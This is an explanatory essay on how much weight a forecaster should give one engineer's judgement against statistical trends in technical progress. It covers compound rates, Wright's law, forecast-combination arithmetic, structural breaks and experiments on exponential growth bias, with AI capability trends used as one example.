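# How far to trust one engineer's judgement of the rate of technical progress

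## Compound rates, trends and the single expert

Forecasters usually predict a technology's cost or performance by calculating how fast it has improved in past measurements and assuming that rate will continue. Often they can also ask someone who builds or researches the technology, who may expect a different rate, perhaps because the easy gains are gone or a better process is nearly ready. The forecaster then has to decide how far to adjust the past rate towards the expert's estimate.

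The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report for the US government, calls one expert's intuitive prediction a "genius forecast" and warns that it is particularly vulnerable to bias. Expert opinion is still the most widely used basis for technology forecasts, according to Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They recommend using it alongside statistical methods, but this advice does not cover what to do when the two disagree.

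### Rates, doubling times and scales

A compound rate is the constant proportion by which a technology improves each year. After n years at a compound rate r, performance is (1 + r)ⁿ times its starting level. The doubling time in years is T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r), so r = 2^(1/T) − 1. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. That is about 41% a year rather than 50%, because the second year's gain builds on the first year's.

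| Doubling time | Improvement per year | Factor after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 228% | about 145,000 |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 |
| 18 months | 59% | 102 |
| 2 years | 41% | 32 |
| 5 years | 15% | 4 |

An error in the estimated rate of progress compounds over time. If one engineer expects a doubling every year and another a doubling every two years, their forecasts differ by a factor of 1.4 after one year and by a factor of 32 after ten.

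A 13% fall in price is the same as a 15% rise in what a dollar buys, so an engineer who says 15% may be describing the same trend as a data series that falls by 13%. The choice of measure can create larger gaps. Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, estimated that the price of lithium-ion cells per unit of energy stored fell by 13% a year between 1992 and 2016. When they also counted the cells' growing energy density as part of the service, the fall was 17% a year. A forecaster should find out which measure an engineer means by 17% before treating the figure as a disagreement about the future.

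The same work gives reason not to treat the trend as a single firm number. The price data used in earlier studies gave rates of decline from 8.8% to 29% a year. If those series are simply extended, cells reach 75 dollars per kilowatt-hour between 2009 and 2027, and 20 dollars between 2015 and 2042. Some of the spread came from mixing prices for cells of different shapes, or prices for cells with those for complete packs.

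Forecasters usually draw such series on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. A constant compound rate appears as a straight line, and a change of rate as a bend. The choice of scale also affects the midpoint between an expert's forecast and another. If one forecast is that performance will grow 32-fold in ten years and the other is 1,024-fold, the ordinary midpoint is 528-fold. That requires 87% improvement a year, close to the 100% in the more optimistic forecast. The midpoint on the logarithmic scale is 181-fold, or 68% a year.

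### Two rules for extending a trend

A trend forecast uses only past data on the technology, extended by a statistical rule. Under one common rule, the generalised Moore's law, cost falls or performance rises at a constant compound rate. Farmer and Lafond write it as p(t) = p(0)e^(μt), where p is the cost and μ is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. It is "generalised" because it applies well beyond chips, with a different rate for each technology, as *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) sets out. In Farmer and Lafond's comparison, solar modules had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive since its early years and coal had shown no long-term trend in 150 years.

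The other rule, Wright's law, goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture. Under this law, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. That percentage is the experience rate, which many authors call the learning rate. *System Price Dynamics for Battery Storage* (Schauf and Schwenen, 2022) puts most published values for batteries between 12% and 30%. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) writes the law as a straight line, y = y(0) + ωx, where y is the logarithm of cost and x is the logarithm of cumulative production. The experience rate is then 1 − 2^ω, so a slope of −0.32 corresponds to 20% per doubling.

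For lithium-ion cells, Ziegler and Trancik estimated an experience rate of 20% alongside the 13% a year. The two figures can both hold if the cumulative market doubled about every 19 months. In general, the two rules describe the same curve when cumulative production grows at a steady compound rate. Sahal pointed this out in 1979. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found that it held closely across 62 technologies, and that the two rules forecast about equally well for them.

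Moore's rule and Wright's law give different forecasts when production changes pace. If the cumulative market for cells began to take four years to double, Moore's rule would still give a 13% fall in cost each year, but Wright's law, with an experience rate of 20%, would give only about 5%. Wright's law therefore needs a forecast of production before it can give a forecast of cost, and a practitioner who knows which factories are being built can supply an input to the rule rather than a competing forecast. Investment matters for the same reason. *The future cost of electrical energy storage based on experience rates* (*Nature Energy*, 2017) found that any one storage technology would need cumulative investment of 175 to 510 billion dollars to reach a terawatt-hour of installed capacity. Market growth projections put that milestone between 2027 and 2040.

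Neither rule includes an upper limit. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, also covers the S-shaped curve, which has an upper limit as one of its parameters. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth, as LessWrong's *technological forecasting* page points out, so early data give little idea of where the limit lies or whether it is near.

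### What a practitioner may know

An engineer can sometimes estimate how far a price can fall by adding up what the materials and manufacturing steps must cost. The 2017 storage estimate included this kind of check on its own trend and found the projected prices feasible. If the raw materials alone cost more than the price a trend line reaches in 2035, the decline will slow before then unless someone changes the materials.

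Practitioners also see results before the public does. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a language model compresses text before its later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share such data. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 noted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the charts ended with three unreleased models, from August, September and November, the last of them well ahead of the company's best public model. Anyone extrapolating from the public series that autumn was missing those points. Outsiders had also tended to overestimate the computation behind Anthropic's models, so they may have misjudged what was driving the gains. This matters for the forecast because, as the National Research Council cautions,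 extrapolation becomes less reliable when the forces behind a trend change.

An engineer who knows what drives a trend may have reason to think that one of the drivers is running out. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In its original data that length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, took a later update to mean growth of about tenfold a year, but expected a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable part of spending on computation. The argument is sound in form, because a share of a budget cannot keep multiplying, and it could not be inferred from the series alone. The timing was harder to get right. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities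 are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described rapid progress.

Inside information can move a forecast in either direction. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project brought its dates for advanced AI sharply forward, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up from AI as large as the one they inferred. Eleven days later, Naam (2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue the opposite case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam estimated that extrapolations of METR's measure gave task lengths 33 times those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times those at Google. Part of that gap may come from the difference between tidy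 test tasks and ordinary work. Neither case relies on one engineer's judgement, but a forecaster who consults one engineer faces the same uncertainty about which way inside information should move the forecast.

### What may distort the judgement

An engineer has usually worked on one part of a system, and parts improve at different speeds. Farmer and Lafond note that the price of solar modules has fallen faster than the cost of the other equipment and work that a solar installation needs. A module engineer who gives a correct rate for modules will therefore mislead a forecaster who wants the cost of solar electricity.

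Attachment can also bias an engineer's judgement. Someone who has given ten years to a process has reasons to believe in it that are unrelated to its prospects, and will mostly see its remaining problems as ones that colleagues are about to solve. Commercial interest can work in either direction, since a firm seeking investors gains from a fast forecast and a firm with old plant to protect gains from a slow one. Farmer and Lafond list vested interest among the sources of bias in expert opinion, along with herding and reliance on common information. Their example is nuclear power in the United States, where forecasts underestimated costs by a factor of about three for several decades. These were an industry's forecasts rather than one person's, and they don't show how much of the error came from motive and how much from bad information that everybody shared.

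### Accuracy, added value and confidence

People deciding whether to trust an expert often confuse three questions: whether the expert is accurate, whether the expert is more accurate than the trend forecast, and whether the expert's figure improves a forecast that already uses the trend. The answers can differ, and a forecaster who has a data series needs the answer to the third.

Suppose a technology will improve by 20% a year and the trend forecast is 25%. An engineer who expects 12% is off by eight points, compared with five for the trend, but the average of the two forecasts is 18.5%, which is off by only 1.5 points. If the engineer instead expects 28%, the error is again eight points but in the same direction as the trend's, and the average of 26.5% is less accurate than the trend alone. The value of averaging therefore depends on whether the engineer and the trend tend to be wrong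 in the same direction. An engineer who just repeats the historical rate may have an excellent record but add nothing to the trend forecast.

A single figure also doesn't show how sure the expert is, so forecasters ask for a range with a stated confidence. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and how often the person turns out to be right. If an engineer gives twenty ranges, each with 80% confidence, about sixteen should contain the true value. If only nine do, the engineer is overconfident. Well-calibrated ranges can still be too wide to be useful, but overconfidence does direct harm when a forecaster gives more weight to people who sound certain. Trend forecasts can be overconfident too. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which error bands based on the fit to past data proved too narrow. But a forecaster can test a statistical rule on dozens of old series in an afternoon,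 while an engineer who makes ten-year forecasts can check very few of them in a career.

The usual remedy is to consult more people, but this reduces only part of the error. Suppose each expert's error combines a part that all the experts share, of typical size S, with an independent personal part, of typical size P. The average of n experts then has an expected squared error of S² + P²/n. If S is three percentage points and P is six, one expert is typically out by 6.7 points and the average of nine by 3.6. Averaging largely cancels the personal errors, such as those from narrow experience or fondness for a project. The shared errors remain however large the panel is, and open discussion can add to them if a dominant member or a wish for agreement pulls everyone the same way. Nothing cancels in a single expert's estimate, so a panel's average can score well even if most of its members score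 poorly.

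## When a judgement adds information to a trend

An engineer's judgement can improve a trend forecast only by reducing its error, so it helps to know how large that error usually is. Researchers measure it by hindcasting, in which they hide the part of an old data series after a certain year, forecast it with a fixed rule and compare the forecast with what happened.

Nagy and colleagues compared six forecasting rules on the costs of 62 technologies, using series between 10 and 39 years long. The rules were Moore's rule, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, Goddard's rule that cost depends on annual production, and two rules that each combine a pair of predictors. One of these two, Nordhaus's combination of Moore's rule and Wright's law, fitted the past well but forecast so poorly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. Wright's law did slightly better than Moore's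 rule, helped by working from actual production figures. The choice among the remaining rules made little difference, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

### How far a trend forecast is likely to miss

Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the forecast error should be for a given technology. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock of typical size K. The shocks accumulate, so a lucky year leaves the technology permanently ahead.

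The forecaster has to estimate the drift, and does so by averaging the last m yearly changes. A forecast h years ahead then goes wrong for two reasons. The shocks of the next h years won't cancel exactly, which adds hK² to the variance of the error. The shocks of the past m years have also pushed the estimated drift away from the true one, with variance K²/m, and the forecaster carries that mistake forward for h years, which adds h²K²/m. Dividing the total error by h gives the error in the average yearly rate. Its standard deviation is

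T = K√(1/h + 1/m).

For solar modules K is 0.15, so progress in a typical year differs from the average by about 15%. With ten years of data and a ten-year horizon, T is 0.15 × √0.2, or 0.067.

These figures are in log points, the natural logarithm of the improvement factor. A rate of 0.30 log points a year multiplies performance by e^0.30, or 1.35, every year. Log points add across years, so ten years at 0.30 total 3.0, which is a 20-fold improvement (e³). If T is 0.067, one standard deviation either way gives a range from 10-fold to 39-fold over ten years.

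Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, with 6,391 hindcasts reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as they expected, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks cancel less than independent shocks would. When they modelled each year's shock as a new shock plus 0.63 of the previous year's new shock, the predicted errors matched the real ones. In the example, this raises T from 0.067 to 0.089. The forecaster must also estimate K from the same few years, and correcting for that brings T to about 0.10. Both corrections are rough for a series of only ten years.

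Even these errors may be too small for a new technology. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs had fallen significantly over the whole series, which removed 13 of the original 66, including nuclear power. A forecaster working in 1970 couldn't have known which ones to remove. Farmer and Lafond also found that costs fluctuate more for technologies that improve faster. On their fitted line, a technology improving at 0.30 log points a year would have a K of about 0.25, well above the 0.15 for solar modules.

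### The best weight on one engineer

Suppose the trend forecast is 0.30 log points a year, or 35%, with the simple T of 0.067. An engineer expects 0.20, or 22%, with a typical error, E, of 0.10. The engineer is less accurate than the trend but may still add information.

If the forecaster gives the engineer a weight w, the combined error is w times the engineer's error plus (1 − w) times the trend's. Its variance is

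w²E² + (1 − w)²T² + 2w(1 − w)rTE,

where r is the correlation between the two errors. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest expected squared error:

w = (T² − rTE) / (T² + E² − 2rTE).

The method goes back to Bates and Granger's *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), which combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could be more accurate than either. The method assumes that neither forecast is biased. If the engineer habitually guesses 0.05 too low, the forecaster should add 0.05 to the guess before combining it with the trend.

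| Error correlation r | Weight on the engineer | Combined rate | Ten-year improvement | Typical error of combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.269 | 15-fold | 0.056 |
| 0.34 | 22% | 0.278 | 16-fold | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 0.285 | 17-fold | 0.066 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 0.300 | 20-fold | 0.067 |

The engineer's own figure would give a sevenfold improvement, but the best forecast is much closer to the trend, even when the engineer's errors and the trend's are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding the engineer's judgement lowers the forecast from 20-fold to 17-fold but reduces its typical error by only 2%.

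A correlation of zero between the engineer's error and the trend's error is hard to achieve. Half of the variance in the trend's error comes from shocks that have not happened yet, such as a shortage of silicon or a price war. An engineer who can't foresee these shocks will miss them too, and in this example that alone produces a correlation of 0.34. Any shared reliance on past data raises the correlation further. If unusual luck sped up progress over the last decade, it will have raised both the estimated trend and the expectations of people who worked through it.

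When the correlation r is above 0.67, the engineer's weight becomes negative. At a correlation of 0.8 it is −23%, so the engineer's low figure would be a reason to raise the forecast. The arithmetic is correct, because an engineer with those errors tends to miss in the same direction as the trend, but by more. However, acting on this result would require great confidence in the value of r, and zero is a more sensible weight.

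High correlation doesn't always count against the engineer. If an engineer had taken full account of the trend and improved on it, so that E was only 0.05, their errors would correlate with the trend's at about 0.75. The best weight on their judgement would still be 100%, because the trend would add no further information.

The weight also depends heavily on T. With the corrected value of about 0.10, the trend is no more accurate than the original engineer, who should then get a weight of about half whether the correlation is zero or 0.5. The ten-year forecast drops from 20-fold to 12-fold. A forecaster who uses the simple formula without this correction will therefore trust the trend too much.

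The length of the record matters for the same reason. With the simple formula and uncorrelated errors, the engineer's weight is 40% if the series has five yearly changes and 23% if it has thirty. This is consistent with *Aggregating predictions from experts*, a review by McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), which reports that statistical models typically do better than human judgement when data are plentiful, and that judgement can help when data are scarce or changing quickly.

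In practice the forecaster has to estimate all these quantities, and Schmittlein, Kim and Morrison showed that this changes which way of combining forecasts works best. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) found in *Forecast combinations* that simple averages are hard to beat, partly because they need no estimated weights. That finding comes mostly from combining several forecasts, often from statistical models, and it doesn't guarantee that averaging the trend with one engineer's forecast won't reduce accuracy. In the example with the simple T, an equal average is more accurate than the trend alone only if the correlation is below 0.26.

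### Treating the engineer's statement as data

Bayesian statistics also leads to this weight. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented the first theory of how to use experts that was wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. The forecaster uses the trend to set a prior, which gives a probability for each possible rate of progress. The forecaster then treats the engineer's statement as evidence, much like a reading from an imperfectly accurate instrument.

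To use an engineer's estimate of 0.20, the forecaster has to judge how likely the engineer would be to give it if the true rate were 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30. If the engineer's firm is raising money and the engineer would say 0.40 whatever the true rate, that answer shouldn't change the forecast, because it is equally likely at every true rate. An estimate of 0.20 that goes against the firm's interest is stronger evidence, because fewer circumstances would produce it.

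Morris proved a simple rule for a single calibrated expert in *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977). The forecaster multiplies the prior probability of each value by the probability the expert gives it, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If both distributions are bell curves, one centred on 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.067 and the other on 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the result is a bell curve centred on 0.269, the same answer as in the table for uncorrelated errors.

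The simple product gives too much weight to an engineer whose errors resemble the trend's. Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) allowed for dependence and found that the combined distribution was quite sensitive to it. Clemen and Winkler (1986) give the formula for any number of sources with normally distributed errors, and for two sources it reduces to the weight above. They trace the dependence to shared information.

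Dependence between sources can severely reduce the information a judgement adds. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the example, an engineer with a typical error of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.5 improves the forecast no more than an independent engineer with a typical error of 0.34.

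### Testing whether the engineer adds anything

If the engineer has made enough past forecasts, the forecaster can estimate directly how much weight to give the judgement. In *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models*, Fair and Shiller (1990) compared pairs of models of the American economy by regressing actual growth on the two models' forecasts of it. If a model's coefficient is clearly different from zero, its forecasts contain information that the other model's lack. Statisticians say that one forecast encompasses another when the other adds no information to it.

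The test is simpler when the two weights must add up to one. For each past forecast, the forecaster records the trend's error (the outcome minus the trend forecast) and the gap (the engineer's forecast minus the trend forecast). If outcomes tended to fall on the engineer's side of the trend, a line fitted through these points slopes upwards. The slope estimates the best weight for the engineer's forecast, because that weight is the covariance of the error with the gap, T² − rTE, divided by the variance of the gap, T² + E² − 2rTE.

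*Information Content of DSGE Forecasts* (2018) compares forecasts from models of the whole economy, built from economic theory, with forecasts made only from past values of the same variables, which are similar to trend forecasts. The theory-based forecasts contained information that the others lacked, and the others added nothing to them. An engineer with that record would deserve full weight. However, researchers could produce a long run of forecasts from each model, which is harder to do with one engineer.

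An engineer's record is usually far too short to show whether their judgement adds information to the trend. For the slope in the example to reach the conventional threshold of two standard errors, the forecaster would need about 9 independent forecasts with known outcomes if the errors are uncorrelated, about 32 if their correlation is 0.34, and about 100 if it is 0.5. With that many forecasts, a real contribution has an even chance of passing the test. A four-in-five chance takes roughly twice as many.

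Nine ten-year forecasts of one technology, made one after another, would take 90 years. An engineer could make one every year instead, but each would overlap the next by nine years, so they would be far from independent. Forecasts for several technologies would help more, although an engineer who is optimistic about batteries may well be optimistic about motors too.

Shorter forecasts produce results sooner, but each contains less information about the long-run rate. If the engineer judges the underlying rate as well as before but can't foresee the yearly shocks, the test would need about 190 one-year forecasts instead of 32 ten-year ones, because a single year's shock is much larger than the difference between the engineer and the trend.

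Fair and Shiller also required that the forecasts use no information from after the date they were made. This rules out forecasts that an engineer remembers but did not record at the time. Few engineers have kept a dated list of numerical forecasts, and hardly any have one long enough to show whether their judgement adds information to the trend. So a forecaster has to take E and r largely from the records of other practitioners, and a few impressive past forecasts should change those values only slightly.

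### When the trend breaks

An engineer's knowledge could be most useful around a structural break, a lasting change in the rate of progress that makes most past data outdated.

Space launch is a recent example. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, collected data on 4,405 launches and found that the average cost of sending a kilogram to orbit fell from about 87,000 dollars in 1960 to 3,868 dollars in 2025. They tested for a change in the relation between cost and cumulative payload and found one in 2010, after which costs fell faster. They linked the change to the introduction of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket that year. A similar test on solar modules showed an acceleration in 2006.

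The paper also fitted its model to data up to 2015 and forecast the next ten years. Costs stayed within the best version's margin of error until 2023, but the results suggested that the method tends to underestimate how far costs will fall. One difficulty was that the payload launched each year grew by an average of 4% a year from 2000 to 2019, but by 31% a year after 2020. Someone who knew in 2015 what satellite operators were planning might have given a better estimate of that growth.

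A possible break in the trend justifies giving the engineer's judgement more weight only if the engineer can foresee it. In the earlier example with the simple T and uncorrelated errors, suppose there is also a one-in-five chance that the average rate over the decade will shift by 0.20 log points, equally likely to be up or down. This raises T from 0.067 to 0.112. If the engineer knows whether the shift will happen and in which direction, E stays at 0.10 and the best weight rises from 31% to 56%. If the engineer can't foresee the shift, it adds the same error to both forecasts and the best weight stays at 31%. General uncertainty about the future is therefore no reason to give the engineer's judgement more weight. The engineer needs specific knowledge, such as the test results of a process that no factory has yet adopted.

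Trend forecasts can also do well despite breaks in the trend. Farmer and Lafond found clear breaks in their data, and the forecast errors they measured already include the effects of those breaks. Their forecast for solar modules used 33 years of prices up to 2013, mostly from before the 2006 acceleration that Terzi and Nicoli detected. At its central rate of 10% a year, the price would have fallen from 0.82 dollars per watt in 2013 to about 0.30 in 2023, before adjusting for inflation. The series that Terzi and Nicoli used gives 0.31 in 2023 dollars, so after adjusting for inflation, modules were somewhat cheaper than forecast. The old trend therefore did well here, although this is only one technology.

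An engineer can also help by recognising that an apparent break in a trend is temporary. When Nagy and colleagues forecast the cost of solar electricity from data ending in 2009, costs had recently risen, partly because materials had become more expensive. Industry experts expected the rise to be short-lived. A line fitted through the whole series implies that costs will drop back to it, while a random walk starts from the latest cost and treats the rise as permanent. The data alone may not show which is right, but an engineer who knows why materials became expensive has relevant evidence.

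Engineers' estimates around a break in a trend need careful reading, because they may not measure the same thing as the trend forecast. Terzi and Nicoli's central forecast for launch costs in 2030 is 1,600 dollars per kilogram, while space engineers expect SpaceX's Starship to bring costs below 500 dollars within a few years of entering service. The forecast is an average over all the world's launches, but the engineers' figure is for one rocket. SpaceX carries about 75% of the world's payload. If Starship took over that share at 500 dollars and everything else cost today's average of 3,868, the overall average would be about 1,340 dollars, which is much closer to the trend forecast than 500 is.

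## Experiments on how people judge growth

An engineer's forecast can be too low for two different reasons. The engineer may state the right compound rate but underestimate the total growth after ten years, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. Or they may do the arithmetic correctly but expect progress to be flatter than the past data suggest, which is called trend damping. Researchers have run experiments on both for over forty years, mostly with students and members of the public. They usually report averages or medians across many people, so a particular engineer may not show either bias.

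### Underestimating compounding

Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment on exponential growth bias in 1975. They asked people to continue exponential series by intuition and fitted a formula to the answers. For a quantity that starts at κ and grows at a compound rate r for t years, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, write the Wagenaar and Sagaria formula for the value people expect as

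ακ(1 + r)^(βt),

where α and β both equal 1 for someone without the bias. In the experiments α was 1 or a little more, but β was typically below 0.2, as Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) report in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. On a logarithmic graph, someone with a β of 0.2 continues the line at a fifth of its true slope. Such a person would expect a technology that improves 32-fold in ten years only to double.

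A longer series didn't help, as the title of the 1978 paper suggests. A more familiar setting didn't help either. In 1979 Wagenaar and Timmers used duckweed spreading over a pond, and people still underestimated the growth. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found much smaller errors when people saw the inverse, decreasing series instead of the increasing one. Engineers may therefore judge a falling cost better than the equivalent rise in performance per dollar. People also differed considerably. When the data came as numbers, about a quarter of them met the statistical standard for a correct answer.

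Later researchers told people the growth rate instead of having them infer it from data. The usual models for this format are Stango and Zinman (2009), who studied household finance, and Levy and Tasoff (2016). *Predictors of Social Distancing and Mask-Wearing Behavior* (2020), a survey that used the format, gave people a starting value, a growth rate and a period and asked for the final value, for example of a bank deposit. Stango and Zinman described the bias with β alone. Levy and Tasoff treated belief as a mixture of compounding and straight-line growth, κ(1 + rt). At 41% a year for ten years, compounding gives 32-fold growth and the straight line gives about 5-fold, so someone halfway between the two would expect about 19-fold.

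People are poor judges of their own skill at estimating exponential growth. Levy and Tasoff (2017) linked exponential growth bias to overconfidence, and people who consistently treat exponential growth as linear tend to be especially sure of their answers. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, by Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), participants strongly overestimated their accuracy even though they were paid for accurate answers. A calculator can prevent arithmetic errors, but it can't correct a misunderstanding of what to calculate. When Cordes and colleagues offered arithmetic help for a price, the amount people would pay had little to do with how much the help improved their answers.

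### Growth rates, doubling times and smaller steps

The wording of the question can greatly change the size of the error. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 227 students at Swiss universities, none of them studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, to imagine a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease and estimate, without a calculator, how many cases there would be after 30 days. About half saw daily growth rates, and the rest saw the equivalent doubling times.

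| Growth stated as | Correct answer | Median answer | Daily growth implied by the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 9.5% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 20% |
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 5.6% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 9.5% |

Growth is easier to estimate from doubling times because people can count the doublings. Thirty days contain ten three-day doublings, whereas few people can multiply by 1.26 thirty times in their heads. But the median student who saw doubling times was still off by a factor of four on the faster outbreak, and two-thirds of that group answered too low.

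Knowing about the bias gave the students little protection. More than 80% of them thought that most other participants had answered too low, but *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020) points out that they made the same mistake themselves. When Schonger and Sele asked how many cases the country would avoid by cutting growth from 26% to 9% a day, the students underestimated the benefit by even more than their answers to the two separate growth questions would imply. An engineer estimating how much a slowdown would matter by 2035 faces the same kind of problem.

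*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans run in the same month. In one, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over the period, by 45.7% on average. Some of this error may come from ignorance of the news rather than a misunderstanding of growth, since people who only vaguely remember a set of figures may well guess numbers that are too close together.

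Lammers and colleagues then tried two corrections. A three-sentence warning that people forget how the spread speeds up partly corrected the guesses about past cases. However, the warning also stated that cases were doubling every three days, which the comparison group was not told, so the improvement may have come from that fact instead. In a cleaner test, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, and had to predict the number 15 days later. Half of them first estimated four intermediate values, three days apart, and their final predictions averaged 2.7 times those of people who estimated only the final number.

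Earlier researchers had mostly found that instruction did little to reduce the bias. Lammers and colleagues suggest that their participants were more willing to learn because the epidemic threatened them personally. If so, the warning might help less with a question about battery prices. The intermediate steps may lose less of their effect, since they turn one hard calculation into five easy ones.

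### The effect of the graph

Engineers often see progress on a graph, and the evidence on how people read graphs is more favourable to them. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extend straight and exponential trends by pointing or giving a number, with varying scales and amounts of noise. People extended straight lines accurately and did well with clean exponential curves, but they underestimated noisy exponential curves whichever way they answered. The best explanation was that people sometimes mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve, which also bends upwards but whose percentage growth falls each year. A logarithmic scale and knowledge of mathematics both reduced the error.

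Hutzler and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed each of 122 people 20 graphs of an epidemic. The participants' predictions were close to the correct values on logarithmic graphs and furthest below them on ordinary graphs of an advanced outbreak. But Melnik-Leroy and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, found that people underestimated growth on ordinary graphs and overestimated it on logarithmic ones, and that they often misread the logarithmic scale when describing the data. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, ran an online experiment that reduced underestimation by showing people past case counts as numbers instead of a graph.

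In *La perception des graphiques*, a lecture on this work, Dehaene (2025) recommended drawing the best-fitting exponential curve over the data, or using a logarithmic scale with many labels. The fitted curve shows the engineer the trend forecast, which is a drawback when the aim is an independent opinion. The logarithmic scale doesn't have this problem.

### Flattening the trend

Trend damping is a different kind of error, and using a calculator doesn't correct it. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989) showed people past data and found that their forecasts fell below rising trend lines and above falling ones. Eggleton (1982) found more damping when the data were noisier. For years the standard explanation was anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one considers. On this account, people start from the last data point or the series average and adjust too little for the trend.

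Apparent damping could also result from the mix of series that participants saw. Bolger and Harvey (1993), like most researchers in the field, gave each participant both rising and falling series. A participant who did not keep the series separate would pull every forecast towards the average trend, which would look like damping.

Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested these explanations in three online experiments. In the first, 662 people saw graphs of a company's sales over 50 periods and predicted the next eight. As expected, they forecast too little growth for the steeper accelerating curves, but they forecast too much for curves that were already levelling off. Adjusting too little from an anchor can't produce a forecast that overshoots, so anchoring can't be a general explanation.

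The second experiment used straight lines and paid participants for accuracy. The 243 people in the analysis continued steep lines less steeply and shallow lines more steeply. They also continued the same line more steeply if the other lines they had seen were steep. In the last experiment, each of 965 people saw only one graph, so they had no other series to blend it with. They still damped the linear and accelerating trends.

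Harvey and Reimers concluded that people expect a trend to resemble the ones they have met before, in the laboratory and in life. They cite Keren (1983), who asked people in Canada and Israel to forecast food prices from figures that rose exponentially. The Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, underestimated the growth much less. If the same holds for technology, an engineer who has spent a career in a fast-moving field should underestimate growth less than one from a slow-moving field, even when both see the same data.

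People's hopes also affect their forecasts, though only slightly. People made higher forecasts when Harvey and Reimers labelled a graph as profits than when they labelled it as losses, but the difference was about 2.5 pixels on a graph where the trend covered 300.

### Damping as good sense

In these experiments the trends continued unchanged apart from random noise, so damping made the forecasts worse. Real trends often change. Populations, tumours and sales of new products may grow exponentially at first and then level off as they run short of room, food or customers. Lawrence and Makridakis themselves thought that damping reflected "a good deal of common sense".

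Statistical forecasters have also found that flattening a trend can improve forecasts. Gardner and McKenzie (1985) used 1,001 real series from a forecasting competition to compare a method that continued the latest trend with one that gradually flattened it. The flattened forecasts were more accurate at longer horizons, as they were in a later competition with 3,003 series. Gardner and McKenzie also concluded that trends should be flattened more when the data are noisier, and people do this too. Averaging an uncertain trend with the typical trend can reduce the expected error, just as combining forecasts can.

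This defence is weaker for technology than for forecasting in general. The competition series came mostly from business and economics, and a forecaster can't use them to predict how soon the cost of a particular technology will stop falling. An engineer who flattened every trend out of habit would have been wrong about solar modules after 2013 and space launch after 2010.

Even when an engineer is right to damp a trend, doing so may add nothing new, because a forecaster can flatten the trend by formula without consulting anyone. If the forecaster has already done this and then averages the result with the estimate of an engineer who damped the same data by eye, the forecast includes the same caution twice. The engineer's lower figure adds more if it rests on specific knowledge, for example that a material is near its physical limit.

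### Whether expertise protects

Mathematical knowledge reduced the error in the graph experiment, but it doesn't remove the bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (2022), the plan for a review of the subject, cites work that found the bias among people with advanced mathematical education. Lammers and colleagues cite similar findings for people with experience of growth processes.

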